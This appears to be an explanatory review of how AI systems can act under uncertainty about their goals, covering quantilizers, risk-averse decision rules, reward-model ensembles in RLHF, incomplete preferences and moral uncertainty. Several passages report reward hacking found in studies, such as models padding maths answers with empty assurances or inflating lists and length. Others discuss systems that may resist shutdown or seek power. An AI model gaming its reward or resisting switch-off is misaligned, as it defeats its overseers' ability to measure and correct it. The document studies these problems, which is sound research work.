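This can happen because the set of possible policies is limited. A system starts by moving almost straight towards its goal, but once it reaches the edge of that set, it has to turn and move along the edge. With each turn, the gain per step shrinks and the risk of moving away from the true goal grows.

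Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, ordinary training at first improved the true reward and then reduced it. The stopping rule prevented this every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops training as soon as continuing could reduce the reward under any goal within the angle, even if it would increase the reward under nearly all the others.

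The rule also depends on θ. If the designer's estimate is too high, training stops too soon. If it is too low, the system may do as much damage as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements. Neth discusses a version that doesn't need θ, in which people watch the results, switch the system off when things get worse and then write a better goal. But harm can take a long time to appear or have other causes, and the system may not let people switch it off.

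#### Not choosing the very best

The other approach suits a designer who knows only the average error. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard a system optimises, such as the quantilizer, which Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer picks an action from the top-scoring proportion q of all actions, rather than the single action with the highest score.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions people ordinarily take, and picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of it. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so if the average error over that distribution is η, the quantilizer's expected error is at most η/q. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action has no such limit, because it can make an extremely rare action certain.

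A smaller q gives a higher score but a weaker guarantee, so the best choice depends on η. If scores under the system's goal are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top q of actions have an average score of 1 − q/2, and the expected true value is at least

1 − q/2 − η/q

The guaranteed expected value is highest when q = √(2η), where q is the fraction of top-scoring actions the system picks from and η is its average error. The amount of uncertainty therefore directly determines the policy here. With an average error of 0.02, the system should pick from the top 20% of actions, which guarantees an expected value of at least 0.8. With an average error of 0.0002, it should pick from the top 2%, which guarantees at least 0.98. Only a system whose average error is zero should always take the highest-scoring action.

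In the railway example with 20 switches, suppose that all settings are equally likely under the base distribution and the goal misjudges only the one setting that causes a crash. A quantilizer with q = 1% then crashes the trains about once in 10,500 choices, while a system that maximises its score crashes them every time. The quantilizer's rate is still far too high for a railway, since it gives about a 9% chance of at least one crash in 1,000 independent choices. The risk also depends on the base distribution, because a quantilizer can make a harmful action up to 1/q times as likely as it is under that distribution. If people already crash trains once in 1,000 choices, a quantilizer with q = 1% might crash them once in 10.

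## Should the system go by the average, the bad cases or the worst case?

After settling every probability, a designer still has to choose how the system uses them to pick a policy. Most of the calculations so far used expected value, which lets a good result under one possible goal make up for a bad result under another. Other decision rules limit how much good results can offset bad ones, so adopting one can change the system's policy even if its uncertainty about the goal stays the same.

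### Six rules for one kitchen

Suppose the kitchen robot is 95% sure of Goal 1. The new recipe then gives 10 with probability 0.95 and −8 with probability 0.05. Asking first gives 9 or 2 with the same probabilities, and the usual recipe always gives 3.

The new recipe has the best average, as in the earlier table, but a designer might prefer a guarantee. A policy's 90% guarantee, which economists call its value at risk, is the highest result it reaches or beats with probability at least 0.9. For the new recipe this is 10, because the bad result has a probability of 0.05. A 99% guarantee has to cover the bad result too, so it drops to −8.

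The lower-tail average (CVaR) is the average score over a stated fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. For the new recipe, half of that 10% score −8 and half score 10, so the average is 1. For asking, half score 2 and half score 9, so the average is 5.5.

Maximin and minimax regret don't use the probabilities. Maximin picks the policy with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret across the goals is smallest. The best possible result is 10 under Goal 1 and 3 under Goal 2. The new recipe's regret can therefore reach 11 and the usual recipe's 7, while asking has a regret of 1 under either goal.

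| Rule | New recipe | Usual recipe | Ask first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.1 | 3 | 8.65 | New recipe |
| 90% guarantee | 10 | 3 | 9 | New recipe |
| 99% guarantee | −8 | 3 | 2 | Usual recipe |
| Average of the worst 10% | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | Ask |
| Worst case (maximin) | −8 | 3 | 2 | Usual recipe |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 11 | 7 | 1 | Ask |

The 90% guarantee would still favour the new recipe even if Goal 2 made it worth −8 million, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how bad the remaining cases are. This is one reason Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) prefer the lower-tail average in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. The action that the lower-tail average favours depends on the size of the tail. In the kitchen, the robot cooks the usual recipe if the designer averages over less than the worst 5.8% of cases, asks if the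 tail is between 5.8% and 55%, and cooks the new recipe above that. At 100%, the lower-tail average is the ordinary average.

A robot that follows maximin cooks the usual recipe even if it is 99.9999% sure of Goal 1. That is hard to defend when the robot has probabilities, but a system that has only a set of possible goals needs a rule that works without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a compromise called the Hurwicz criterion, which gives a weight α to each policy's best result and 1 − α to its worst. Under this rule, the robot asks when α is between 1/7 and 10/11. The earlier calculation gave the same thresholds for p, because no policy does better under Goal 2 than under Goal 1. Choosing how optimistic the robot should be, by setting α, therefore has the same effect here as giving it a probability for Goal 1.

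A designer who can only narrow the probability to a range can use a rule called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin). The designer calculates each policy's expected value at every probability in the range, then chooses the policy whose lowest expected value is highest. If p lies between 0.85 and 0.99, the lowest expected value is 7.3 for the new recipe and 7.95 for asking, so the robot asks. If the designer had used only the midpoint, 0.92, the robot would have cooked the new recipe.

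Under minimax regret, adding an option that the robot would never choose can change which option it does choose, although the rule looks attractive in the table and Regan and Boutilier use it to find policies when the reward function is only partly known. If the robot can't ask, it cooks the usual recipe, whose largest regret is 7, against 11 for the new recipe. Suppose we add a reckless recipe worth 20 under Goal 1 and −30 under Goal 2. The robot won't cook it, because its regret can reach 33. But the reckless recipe raises the usual recipe's regret under Goal 1 to 17, while the new recipe's largest regret is still 11, so the robot switches to the new recipe.

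### Blending the average with the bad cases

Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL), which Brown and colleagues proposed in 2020, lets the designer set a point between the average and the bad cases. The system learns a probability distribution over reward functions from human demonstrations and then looks for the policy that maximises

λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × (lower-tail average)

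With λ = 1 it maximises the mean reward, and with λ = 0 it considers only the tail. In the kitchen, with a 10% tail, the robot asks unless λ is above 0.91.

The tail in this formula consists of the goals under which a policy does worst. To find them, the system first averages over luck, which gives the policy one value for each candidate goal, and then picks out the goals with the lowest values. A policy that often turns out badly by chance but has the same average value under every goal gets no penalty.

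The original method needed a small world with known rules, but Javed and colleagues extended it to robots that learn by trial and error. At each step, their program runs the current policy, scores the same runs under every candidate goal, finds the goals in the tail, and adjusts the policy with extra weight on them. With λ = 0.5 and a 10% tail, a goal in the tail counts eleven times as much as an equally probable goal outside it.

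In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a target, and the direct route crossed grey ground of unknown value. The robot assigned the ground a 5% chance of being worth −500, 5% of −40, 20% of 0, 30% of 40 and 40% of 50. The average is +5, so crossing looks slightly better than harmless, but the worst 10% of that distribution averages −270. With a high λ the robot drove straight across, and with a low one it went around. With pure caution (λ = 0), training became unstable, and the resulting policy was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 both on average and in the tail.

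Another test had a robot learn to pick up rubbish from three pairs of demonstrations, with the better one in each pair marked. The better demonstrations also happened to spend more time in a white central area. In the average of the candidate goals, staying in that area counted about as much as picking up rubbish, and a robot that maximised this average collected 1.6 pieces per run. With λ = 0.8, the BROIL robot collected 8.4. Many of the candidate goals penalised time in the white area, so a cautious robot scored better by collecting rubbish than by staying there. Javed and colleagues report similar gains in the video game Boxing, where their system finished 23.9 points ahead of its opponent on average and no other method finished more than 1.7 ahead.

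They chose the best λ for each of these two tasks after seeing the results, which makes the method look better than it is. The gains also need explaining, because if the true goal were a random draw from the robot's distribution, no policy could do better on average than the best policy for the mean reward. So either the distribution was wrong, which is likely after only three comparisons, or training failed to find the best policy for the mean reward.

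### A formula that runs from the average to the worst case

The same question arises when training language models with a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus β times the KL divergence between its behaviour and that of the model it started from. This penalty limits how far the behaviour can drift. Where the reward model is wrong, the language model can learn to exploit the errors, which is called reward hacking. A designer who has several reward models, or a probability distribution over each response's reward, needs a rule for turning the range of possible rewards into a single number.

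Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one by imagining an adversary. The designer gives probability pᵢ to each possible reward rᵢ of a response. The adversary may replace these with other probabilities Qᵢ to make the response look bad, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

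effective reward = minimum over Q of [ Σᵢ Qᵢ rᵢ + β Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/pᵢ) ]

Setting the derivative for each Qᵢ to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

Qᵢ = pᵢ e^(−rᵢ/β) / Z, with Z = Σⱼ pⱼ e^(−rⱼ/β)

The adversary therefore shifts probability towards low rewards, and shifts more when β is small. It follows that log(Qᵢ/pᵢ) = −rᵢ/β − log Z. Substituting this into the first formula makes the terms with rᵢ cancel, which leaves

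effective reward = −β log Z = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Suppose ten reward models score a response, and eight give it 1 while two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −0.84 | −2.6 |

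As β grows, the effective reward approaches the mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score, −1. The last column is exact when the possible rewards follow a bell curve. For the ten models, it is a good approximation at large β, but at β = 0.1 it falls far below the worst score that any model gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this approximation as a default for small ensembles, which contain too little data to estimate anything finer. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

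They use one β to set both how far a language model should move from its starting point and how much weight its designer should give to low scores. These are separate questions, and they acknowledge that using one β for both is a convenience.

Their derivation has an optimistic counterpart, β log E[e^(r/β)], which gives the same ten scores an effective reward of 0.81 at β = 1, above their mean of 0.6. It comes from a Bayesian approach that treats a response with reward r as "optimal" with a probability proportional to e^(r/β). When r is uncertain, the designer averages e^(r/β) over its possible values. Because the exponential curve gets steeper as it rises, a reward above the mean raises this average more than an equally likely reward the same distance below the mean lowers it. At β = 1, a response certain to earn 0.6 gets a weight of 1.82, while the disputed response, with the same mean,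 gets 2.25.

Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic version the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model when robustness isn't a concern, but this holds only under the formula they assume for being "optimal". A designer who averages the ordinary RLHF objective over the possible rewards ends up using the mean reward, with no optimism or pessimism, because the KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward.

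### When a penalty for uncertainty changes the choice

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty can change the ranking of policies only if the penalty is larger for some policies than for others. Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, state this condition for rules that assign medical treatments to patients. They assume that a measured outcome R overstates the true benefit by at most a known amount U, so the true benefit is at least R − U. A treatment rule's guaranteed value is then its measured value minus the average U of the treatments it assigns.

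Suppose drug X scores 0.8 and drug Y scores 0.7. If both scores could be too high by the same amount, X still has the higher guaranteed value. But if X's score could be 0.3 too high and Y's only 0.1, the guaranteed values are 0.5 and 0.6, so Y is the better choice. Ishikawa and Tamano note one exception to the idea that equal limits on the error don't change the ranking. Benefits in their model can't be negative, so when the limit is 0.3, a patient who scores 0.1 can lose only 0.1. A drug that gives half its patients 0.1 and the other half 0.8 averages 0.45, which is less than a drug that gives everyone 0.5. But the first drug has a guaranteed value of 0.25, compared with 0.2 for the second.

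The same condition applies to the formula with β. If the ten models disagreed in exactly the same way about every response, the effective reward would be the mean minus a constant, and every value of β would give the same ranking.

The result also depends on whether the designer applies the penalty to single responses or to the whole policy. Suppose a system answers two questions and has two candidate goals. One goal gives 1 to a formal answer and −1 to a casual one, the other does the reverse, and both give −0.5 to a bland answer. If the system scores each answer by its worst case, it gives two bland answers, which total −1 under either goal. One formal and one casual answer would have totalled 0. BROIL can find this combination because it evaluates whole policies, but the usual rules for reward models score each response separately.

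### Do several reward models help?

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the mean, the worst case and a variance penalty. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained ensembles of five smaller models on its preferences. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the preferences, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

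Coste and colleagues first tested the rules with best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, all three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean data and 75% with noisy data. With noisy data, however, the mean rule led to overoptimisation, in which true quality fell while the ensemble's score kept rising. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty prevented this. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, the two cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times larger, and it reduced quality noticeably.

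Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size, from five separately pretrained networks. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed about the outputs of a language model trained against one of them. Best-of-n summaries chosen with a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of separately pretrained models raised it to 90%. The rule for combining the models' scores mattered less than the variety of the models. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, while taking the worst case generally did worse than the alternatives.

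More recent work gives caution a firmer basis when the errors are independent random noise in each response's score. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, prove that in this case a policy that moves less towards responses with noisy scores is no more likely than an ordinary one to end up worse than the starting policy. In their example with three responses, the one with the lowest true reward has by far the noisiest score. Ordinary optimisation does worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, while the cautious version does so 0.15% of the time. They also trained 80 ordinary and 80 cautious policies for each of several combinations of language model and reward model, and the cautious policies' results varied less. They describe this as a trade-off, since the ordinary policy may get a higher reward when the scores are accurate.

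Training that ignores uncertainty can give the most influence to the least reliable scores. A common method scores a group of responses, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's spread. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that when a confusing response gets a very high score by mistake, this procedure gives it an outsized influence on the next update.

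### Errors that the models share

If all ten reward models give a bad response a reward of 1, its effective reward is 1 at every value of β, so using the mean, a variance penalty or the worst case gives the same wrong score. Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in one set of training data, but roughly 50% of the answers produced after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length on one task, and on another, where the models scored factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, probably because the models extrapolate in the same way once responses no longer resemble the training data.

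Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can reveal. Let J models each have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between their errors. Then

variance of the average error = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With ten models and σ² = 1, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
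|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The two columns always add up to σ², so for a given size of individual error, the models disagree most when their average is most reliable. Disagreement is still informative when some responses produce larger errors than others, but a variance penalty can't detect error that the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove that nothing computed from the scores alone can detect it. If every model overrates long answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as if long answers really were 2 points better.

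These correlations can be large even between models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

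Training a system against a panel brings out the errors its evaluators share. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, rewarded a small language model for maths solutions that an evaluator rated correct without seeing the right answers. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct. Averaging four evaluators from different families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. By contrast, accuracy fell only slightly with a single evaluator that saw the right answer for just 1% of the problems. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test a worst-case rule, which might have done better than the average if even one of the four had scored the empty assurances low.

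*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for large ensembles. If the reward models have no systematic bias, the gap between the resulting system's true reward and the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models. Adding models doesn't remove a bias that they all share.

In a comparison by Afrin and Shihab, five judges picked the best of 32 attempts at each of 120 maths problems. Using the plain average of the judges' scores picked a correct answer for 12 problems. Using the worst case, a variance penalty or a weighting based on the correlations each picked 13, and the best single judge picked 9. The test can't distinguish 12 from 13, so it gives no sign that caution improves much on averaging the judges. The model that wrote the attempts was weak, though, and a better one might reveal a difference.

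Caution can also mean keeping the system close to its original behaviour, without any estimate of uncertainty. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this made reward hacking worse. They trained a language model with three strengths of this restriction, then let each version learn from an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the restriction got stronger. Three runs are weak evidence, since three numbers come out in increasing order one time in six by chance. Their explanation is also doubtful, because it requires the restricted versions to write much less varied responses, and they found almost no difference in the variety of the models' word choices before the training with reward models.

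### Is caution worth its price?

Coste and colleagues judged each rule by the average true quality of the responses. A pessimistic rule that wins by that standard is better at maximising expected value, so its success is not an argument for risk aversion. It shows that the ensemble's mean was too high for the responses the system chose, as expected from the winner's curse. A designer with a good prior would already have marked those responses down, because a strange response with a high score is more likely to be overrated than excellent. Much of the practical case for pessimism is therefore a reason to improve the estimates.

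True risk aversion goes further, since it accepts a lower average even when the estimates are right. In the kitchen, asking instead of cooking the new recipe lowers the average by 0.45 and raises the worst result from −8 to 2. Cooking the usual recipe instead of asking lowers the average by another 5.65 and raises the worst result only to 3. The first trade seems reasonable, but the second seems poor, and the usual complaint about maximin is that it requires trades like the second.

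The main theoretical argument for expected value is that other rules can make a system abandon its own plans. Suppose that in the morning the robot thinks there is an 85% chance that the human will be too hungry to care what she eats, in which case any dinner is worth 10. The robot will find out whether she cares before it cooks. If she does, Goal 1 is 95% probable, as before. If the robot judges plans by the worst 10% of cases, then in the morning "cook the new recipe if she cares" is worth 8.65 and "ask if she cares" is worth 8.475, so it plans to cook without asking. In the evening it learns that she cares. By the same rule, the new recipe is now worth 1 and asking is worth 5.5, so the robot drops its plan, although it had foreseen this situation. A robot that maximises expected value would choose the new recipe both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1988 proof by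 Hammond that anyone who departs from expected utility must either be inconsistent over time in a way like this or stop judging choices purely by their consequences. Defenders of other rules either deny that their rule has this flaw or accept it.

Diminishing returns can make a system that maximises expected value somewhat cautious, but this kind of caution about small stakes can imply implausibly strong caution about larger ones. Rabin proved that a person who maximises expected utility and would always refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Diminishing returns also fail to explain some people's caution. Someone who enjoys a second cup of coffee as much as the first may still prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two.

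Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is meant for people like this. It starts from the worst result and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability instead of the probability itself. If the function squares the probability, the new recipe is worth −8 + 0.95² × 18 = 8.25 and asking is worth 2 + 0.95² × 7 = 8.32, so the robot asks. This changes only the attitude to risk and leaves the values of the dishes as they were.

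A stronger reason for caution is that the designer may have the probabilities wrong. The lower-tail average helps here because it depends less on the exact balance between probable goals and gives weight to goals the designer may have underrated. Neither it nor maximin protects against a goal that is missing from the list, since even maximin looks for the worst case only among the listed goals.

The common defence of expected value, that gains and losses even out in the long run, also works poorly for uncertainty about goals, because the true goal, unlike luck, may stay the same from one dinner to the next. If Goal 2 is right, a robot that cooks the new recipe every night gets −8 every night. But if the robot expects to cook 1,000 dinners, asking on the first evening has the higher expected value. Asking loses 1 point once, and its 5% chance of preventing a loss of 11 points at every dinner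 gives an expected gain of 550 points.

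## What if people's values have no single correct ranking?

The rules for combining probable goals all assume that one of those goals is right and the system doesn't know which. But a person torn between a tasty dinner and a healthy one may not have a ranking of the two. If she doesn't, asking her more questions won't reveal one, and a probability distribution over rankings would misdescribe her.

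### A small improvement that settles nothing

Suppose she scores risottos from 0 to 10 on taste and from 0 to 10 on health, and has no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

| Dish | Taste | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Rich risotto | 9 | 3 |
| Rich risotto with better stock | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| Light risotto | 5 | 8 |

She prefers the rich risotto with better stock to the plain rich one because it is better on both counts. She has no preference between the plain rich risotto and the light one. If that meant they were equally good, any improvement to the rich one would make her prefer it, so she would choose the version with better stock over the light risotto. But she still has no preference between those two, so her preferences are incomplete.

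A robot that is only uncertain about her values behaves differently. Suppose it assigns equal probability to her caring only about taste and her caring only about health. The rich risotto then has a mean reward of 6 and the light one 6.5, so a robot that maximises mean reward serves the light one. If the means were equal, it would be indifferent, and the smallest improvement to either dish would settle the choice.

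The difference is less clear in people. She might think for an hour and end up firmly preferring the light risotto, and it would be hard to tell whether she had discovered her ranking or made one up.

### Impossibility theorems as lower bounds on uncertainty

A torn diner may just need more time. Eckersley has an argument that is harder to dismiss, because it starts from proofs that no complete ranking can satisfy several widely shared moral intuitions at once. The proofs come from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has found many of them, and one of the simplest goes like this:

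1. World 1 contains a small number of very happy people.
2. World 2 makes them slightly happier and adds a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. Since nobody is worse off and the extra lives are worth living, world 2 is at least as good as world 1.
3. World 3 has as many people as world 2, all equally well off, at a level just above that of the added people. If there are enough of them, the gain in equality makes world 3 at least as good as world 2.
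4. World 4 makes everyone in world 3 slightly happier, so it is better than world 3. Their lives are still barely worth living.
5. Some very happy populations are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. If world 1 is one of these, it is at least as good as world 4.

The comparisons form a circle, so any complete ranking has to break at least one of the four requirements in steps 2 to 5. Eckersley asks how much uncertainty is needed to avoid breaking any of them outright.

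With a partial ranking, a system can leave comparisons open, but it must leave at least two open. If the comparisons in steps 2 to 4 all hold, world 4 must be better than world 1, which violates the last requirement instead of leaving it open. The same problem arises whichever single comparison is left open.

If a system assigns probabilities to complete rankings, the probabilities of breaking each requirement must add up to at least 1, because every ranking breaks at least one. In a circle of n comparisons, at least one requirement therefore has at least a 1/n chance of being broken, which is 25% here. A system that reported 90% confidence in each of the four would be incoherent, because no distribution over rankings gives those numbers.

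The bound gets weaker as the circle gets longer, and with 20 comparisons a system could be 95% sure of each. The theorem doesn't apply to anyone who rejects one of its requirements. Some philosophers reject one by accepting that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one such answer into a system while people disagree so much. Learning the ranking from people doesn't avoid the problem either, since people who judge the worlds two at a time may produce the same circle.

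Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others, except those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. This looks doubtful if the uncertainty is expressed as probabilities over goals, because a system with nothing left to learn maximises the mean reward just as it would maximise the reward for a single known goal. The conjecture may hold better for a system with a partial ranking, which has no reason to fight over outcomes it can't compare. But power is useful for almost every objective, and even a system with a partial ranking prefers an option that is better by every objective.

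### What forced choices teach a learner

Designers usually collect preferences by showing people two options and asking for a winner. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues work out what a learner will conclude if the person can't compare the two. They assume that, when she has to choose, she weighs taste against health with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. Let t be the average weight on taste and τ its standard deviation, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the advantages of dish x over dish y in taste and in health. Then

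chance that she picks x ≈ Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / (τ |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.11, she picks the rich risotto over the light one about 31% of the time. She picks the better stock over the plain version practically every time, because no weighting favours the plain one.

A learner that assumes a single scale infers that she prefers the light risotto, 6.5 to 6, and chooses wrongly on three evenings in ten. As in the off-switch game, a robot that is sure of its estimate has no reason to defer to a person who errs. It expects 6.5 from serving the light risotto and about 6.35 from letting her decide, so it never asks. But the loss of about 0.15 that it avoids isn't real, because she doesn't regard the rich risotto as worse.

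Benavoli and colleagues therefore want to let people say that they can't compare two options. In a test with simulated choices, the human could keep several options from a set instead of naming one. From 100 such choices, their program learned two value functions that reproduced them. A robot with two such functions can rule out an action only if another is better on both. The paper proves that such a robot never rules out deferring to a rational human.

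That result is weaker than it may sound. Suppose the light risotto is the usual dish, and she keeps it unless a proposal is both tastier and healthier. If the robot proposes the rich one and waits, she gets the light one. If it serves the rich one without asking, her meal is tastier but less healthy. Neither outcome is better on both counts, so bypassing her isn't ruled out either. The paper protects her say in the matter only by adding a rule that an undecided robot takes no action.

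### Giving some instructions strict priority

For some conflicts, the paper recommends an order of priority instead of an open comparison. Its main case is an instruction to shut down. A designer could give the robot a bonus for following the instruction, on top of its reward for tasks. The bonus has to depend on what the human said, since a fixed bonus for being on or off would give the robot a reason to resist shutdown or to cause it. This dependence is hard to learn from examples, because if the data don't record what the human said, the robot learns whichever response was more common.

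The bonus also has to be large enough. If a task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 11 outweighs one task but not three. An infinite bonus outweighs any number of tasks, but infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so the robot ranks good and bad work equally and becomes useless. The paper's solution is a lexicographic ranking, in which the robot first compares plans by whether they obey the instruction and considers the tasks only to break ties. Such values are called non-Archimedean because no number of small gains adds up to the large one.

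Strict priority causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else may refuse to fetch coffee by car. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But in their model, the robot either obeys or doesn't. If it instead ranked plans first by the probability that it will obey, it would give up any amount of useful work to make its off switch a billionth more reliable.

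### Rules for moral uncertainty

Philosophers have proposed more general rules for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing with the money. An impartial theory, which the winner considers 40% likely, strongly favours giving to a malaria charity. A theory of special obligations, which the winner considers 60% likely, mildly favours giving to the winner's family. The numbers for these two options are Makins's. A third option, invented here, is a mixed gift that makes the family secure and gives the charity the rest.

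| | Impartial theory (40%) | Family theory (60%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the charity | 1,000 | 40 | 424 |
| All to the family | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Mixed gift | 700 | 57 | 314 |

Following the favourite theory means doing what the most probable theory recommends, however much is at stake under the other theory, so the family gets everything. Maximising expected choiceworthiness applies the mean-reward rule to moral theories, where "choiceworthiness" means how strongly a theory supports an option. Under this rule, the charity gets everything. Makins compares weighing the stakes in this way to wearing a seat belt even though a crash is unlikely.

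The third approach, suggested by Nick Bostrom and others, treats the theories as delegates in a parliament who bargain and vote. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2023) examines this idea using bargaining theory. The outcome depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Suppose they would then draw lots, with a 40% chance that the impartial delegate decides. The draw is worth 406 to that delegate and 52 to the family delegate. The mixed gift is the only option worth more than the draw to both delegates, so they agree on it.

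### The problem of a common scale

Expected choiceworthiness ranks the charity first, but that result depends on the units, as the kitchen robot's choice did. With the original scores, the charity ranks first whenever the impartial theory is more than about 5% probable, because that theory's numbers are so large. Multiplying all of the family theory's scores by 100 puts the mixed gift first with 3,700, and multiplying them by 1,000 puts the family first. Makins points out that nothing within the theories determines which multiple is right.

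One response is rescaling, which the robot examples already used. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) includes a version called variance voting, which gives every theory the same spread of scores. It selects the mixed gift in the lottery winner's case, but it does so by assuming that the same amount is at stake under every theory.

In 2020, Jennifer Rose Carr proposed avoiding the problem by spreading probability over hypotheses about how valuable each option really is, all on one scale, rather than over theories whose units must then be compared. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that this doesn't by itself justify the shared scale. If someone can't decide between two philosophers' views on eating fish, a list of scores from each philosopher doesn't help, because the lists may still use different units.

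Aboodi does describe a case where Carr's approach works. A diner called Inti is deciding whether to eat a fish, and she has conflicting intuitions about how much animal suffering matters. If it is negligible, she scores eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. If it matters as much as human suffering, she scores eating at −6, while avoiding stays at −1 because she would be just as disappointed. With equal probabilities, eating averages −2.5 and avoiding −1, so she leaves the fish. The comparison is legitimate because she scored both hypotheses in the same unit, her disappointment at missing a meal. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* similarly argues for comparing only theories that share strong enough principles.

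An AI system that learns from one person could use Inti's method if that person can make such comparisons. A system that combines scores from many people, or from several ethical theories, is in the same position as the reader with two lists.

A parliament avoids some of these problems. In the lottery winner's case, each delegate compares the deal with the draw on its own scale, so changing the units doesn't affect the result. Eckersley objects that parliaments don't escape the impossibility theorems, which is right, since any complete ranking the delegates agree on will break one of the requirements. Eckersley also objects that parliaments still face an exchange-rate problem, but that depends on how the delegates decide. If several deals beat the draw, they need another rule to choose among them, and only some such rules depend on units.

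### Averaging before or after the facts are known

Even with a common scale and agreed probabilities, "expected value" can mean several things. Dietrich and Jabarian (2019), in *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, consider a person who gives equal probability to two risk-averse moral views. Under either view, an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 1, less than the average of 2. The person can choose a guaranteed outcome, worth 4 under one view and 0 under the other, or a coin toss between an outcome that both views value at 4 and one that both value at 0.

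| What each view evaluates, before the person averages | Certain outcome, disputed value | Coin toss, agreed values |
|---|---|---|
| The option, with the facts still uncertain (the standard method) | 2 | 1 |
| The final outcome, with nothing uncertain | 2 | 2 |
| The overall chances of 4 and 0, with everything uncertain | 1 | 1 |
| The chances of 4 and 0 once the facts are known but the right view isn't | 1 | 2 |

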